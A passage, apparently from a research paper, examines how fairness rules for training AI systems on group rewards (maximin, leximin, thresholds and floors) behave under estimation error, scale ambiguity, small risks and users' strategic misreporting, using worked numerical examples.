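None of these experiments tested how maximin or a threshold for people performs when welfare estimates are wrong, as estimates from learned rewards often will be. Even with equal groups, Chakraborty and colleagues' single reward model predicted only 69% of choices correctly. On 400 prompts, Huang and colleagues compared the scores a small model gave its own answers with GPT-4o's scores. Agreement dropped sharply once they included prompts on which the small model's scores varied widely.

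When people's levels are estimated with error, a strict floor becomes more demanding as the number of users grows, even if no one's needs have changed. Suppose that 1,000 people are all at 10.5, the line is at 10, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5. About 160 people will appear to be below the line, so a system that gives everyone enough will fail a requirement that nobody be below it. To have a 95% chance that no estimate is below 10, the system would have to bring everyone up to about 11.9. With a million people, it would have to bring everyone up to about 12.7.

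Maximin is at least as sensitive to these errors. If the same 1,000 people are all at exactly 10, the lowest estimate will be about 8.4 on average, and the system will be trained to help whoever happened to get it. The average of the worst-off 5%, which Hertweck and colleagues propose, is steadier because it includes 50 people. But including more people also makes it less responsive to one person who really is badly off. If someone is at 0, raising that person to 10 improves the average by at most 0.2.

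A related problem arises when one group's reward hardly rises whatever the system does. Chakraborty and colleagues' method always trains on the group with the lowest reward. Suppose one group starts at 2 and gains 0.01 from each update, while another starts at 8 and would gain 1. If these rates stay constant, the first group will receive 600 updates before the second receives any. The penalty for moving away from the original model might end training sooner, but that would not help the second group.

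With a floor of 5, the first group would need only 300 updates before other aims counted. But if that group can never rise above 4, no model meets the condition and the fallback rule applies. This is Harsanyi's example of the expensive treatment, applied to training. It is a prediction, and these studies do not report such a case.

### Rewards on different scales

A more basic difficulty is that learned rewards may not support comparisons between people. The formula for predicting choices uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding 5 to all of one group's rewards leaves every predicted choice the same, but it can change which answer maximin selects.

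| Answer | Group A | Group B | Lowest | Group B plus 5 | Lowest after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Second | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 |

Maximin selects the first answer before the change and the second answer after it, although both versions fit the groups' choices equally well. So the choices alone cannot determine which group is worst off. Leximin and threshold rules have the same problem because they also depend on levels, while pairwise choices provide information only about differences.

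Those differences are also hard to compare between groups. If one group prefers an answer 90% of the time and another prefers it 99% of the time, the differences are about 2.2 and 4.6. The second group chooses more consistently, but this doesn't show that the answer benefits its members twice as much.

Adding the same constant to everyone's level can change how prioritarian formulas rank options. Chen and colleagues point out that alpha fairness requires positive utilities, and they suggest adding a constant where necessary. With γ = 2, S is the best of the five options, but U becomes the best if we add 10 to everyone's level in every option. Scores like SITAlign's, which run from −36 to 0, would need such a constant, and its size would partly determine how much priority the worse off receive. It would not affect maximin or leximin rankings.

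Measuring each group's gain over the original model cancels out the unknown constant, but it treats the group that gained least as the worst off. If a system raises one person from 9 to 9.5 and another from 2 to 6, the first would get priority for having gained less, despite being much better off. A better remedy is to anchor the scale to something that means the same for everyone, as GPT-4's judgments of harmlessness did for SITAlign's threshold. For welfare, the anchor might be whether a user can complete an essential task, such as applying for a benefit.

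### Small risks

A one-in-a-million chance of a bad answer barely changes an objective based on expected reward, but it is enough to violate a threshold that applies to every possible outcome. A language model normally gives some probability to almost any sequence of words, including harmful ones, so requiring that no possible answer leave anyone below the threshold would rule out nearly every model.

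Minimising the expected shortfall avoids this, but the problem returns when many people each face a small risk. If ten million people each have a one-in-a-million chance of falling 5 units short, the expected total is 50 units, and ex post absolute priority would require giving up any benefit above the line to reduce that total to 49. Both points are inferences from the rules, not findings from the studies of training, which used expected rewards.

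### False reports

People may also misreport their views or their welfare to influence the result. Basili and colleagues prove that if an odd number of people choose the threshold by simple majority rule, and each prefers thresholds closer to their own ideal, nobody can get a result they like better by misstating that ideal. For example, if the ideals on a single scale are 6, 8, 10, 12 and 15, the majority choice is the middle one, 10. The person who wants 12 gains nothing by asking for 30, because 10 is still in the middle.

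The proof covers opinions about the line but not claims about who is below it. Basili and colleagues assume that each person's achievements can be observed and verified. This assumption is reasonable for school attendance or access to clean water, but much less so for how well an AI system serves someone's private aims.

The five options show how much depends on that assumption. Under leximin, the third person could not use bargaining power and ended up with 7. Suppose this person now reports a level of 1 in every option except U and tells the truth about U. The lowest reported level is then 2 in U and 1 everywhere else, so both maximin and leximin select U. The third person gets 40, and the first falls from 6 to 2. The same lie also succeeds under the shortfall rule with a line at 10. Ranking by total welfare is no safer, because anyone can exaggerate how much they would gain from their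 favourite option.

A floor is less vulnerable to this. With a floor of 5, U is unacceptable because the first person has 2 there, and nothing the third person reports can change that. But the fallback rule is still vulnerable. If the third person reports 1 in every option except U, no option appears to meet the floor. A fallback that minimises the total shortfall from 5 then selects U, because the shortfall is 3 in U but appears to be 4 in S, M and L and 6 in H.

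Developers could reduce the incentive to lie by basing the floor on things they can check, such as error rates in each language or whether people with disabilities can use the system. The floor would then protect less of what matters to users, but nobody could lower another person's protection by exaggerating their own needs.
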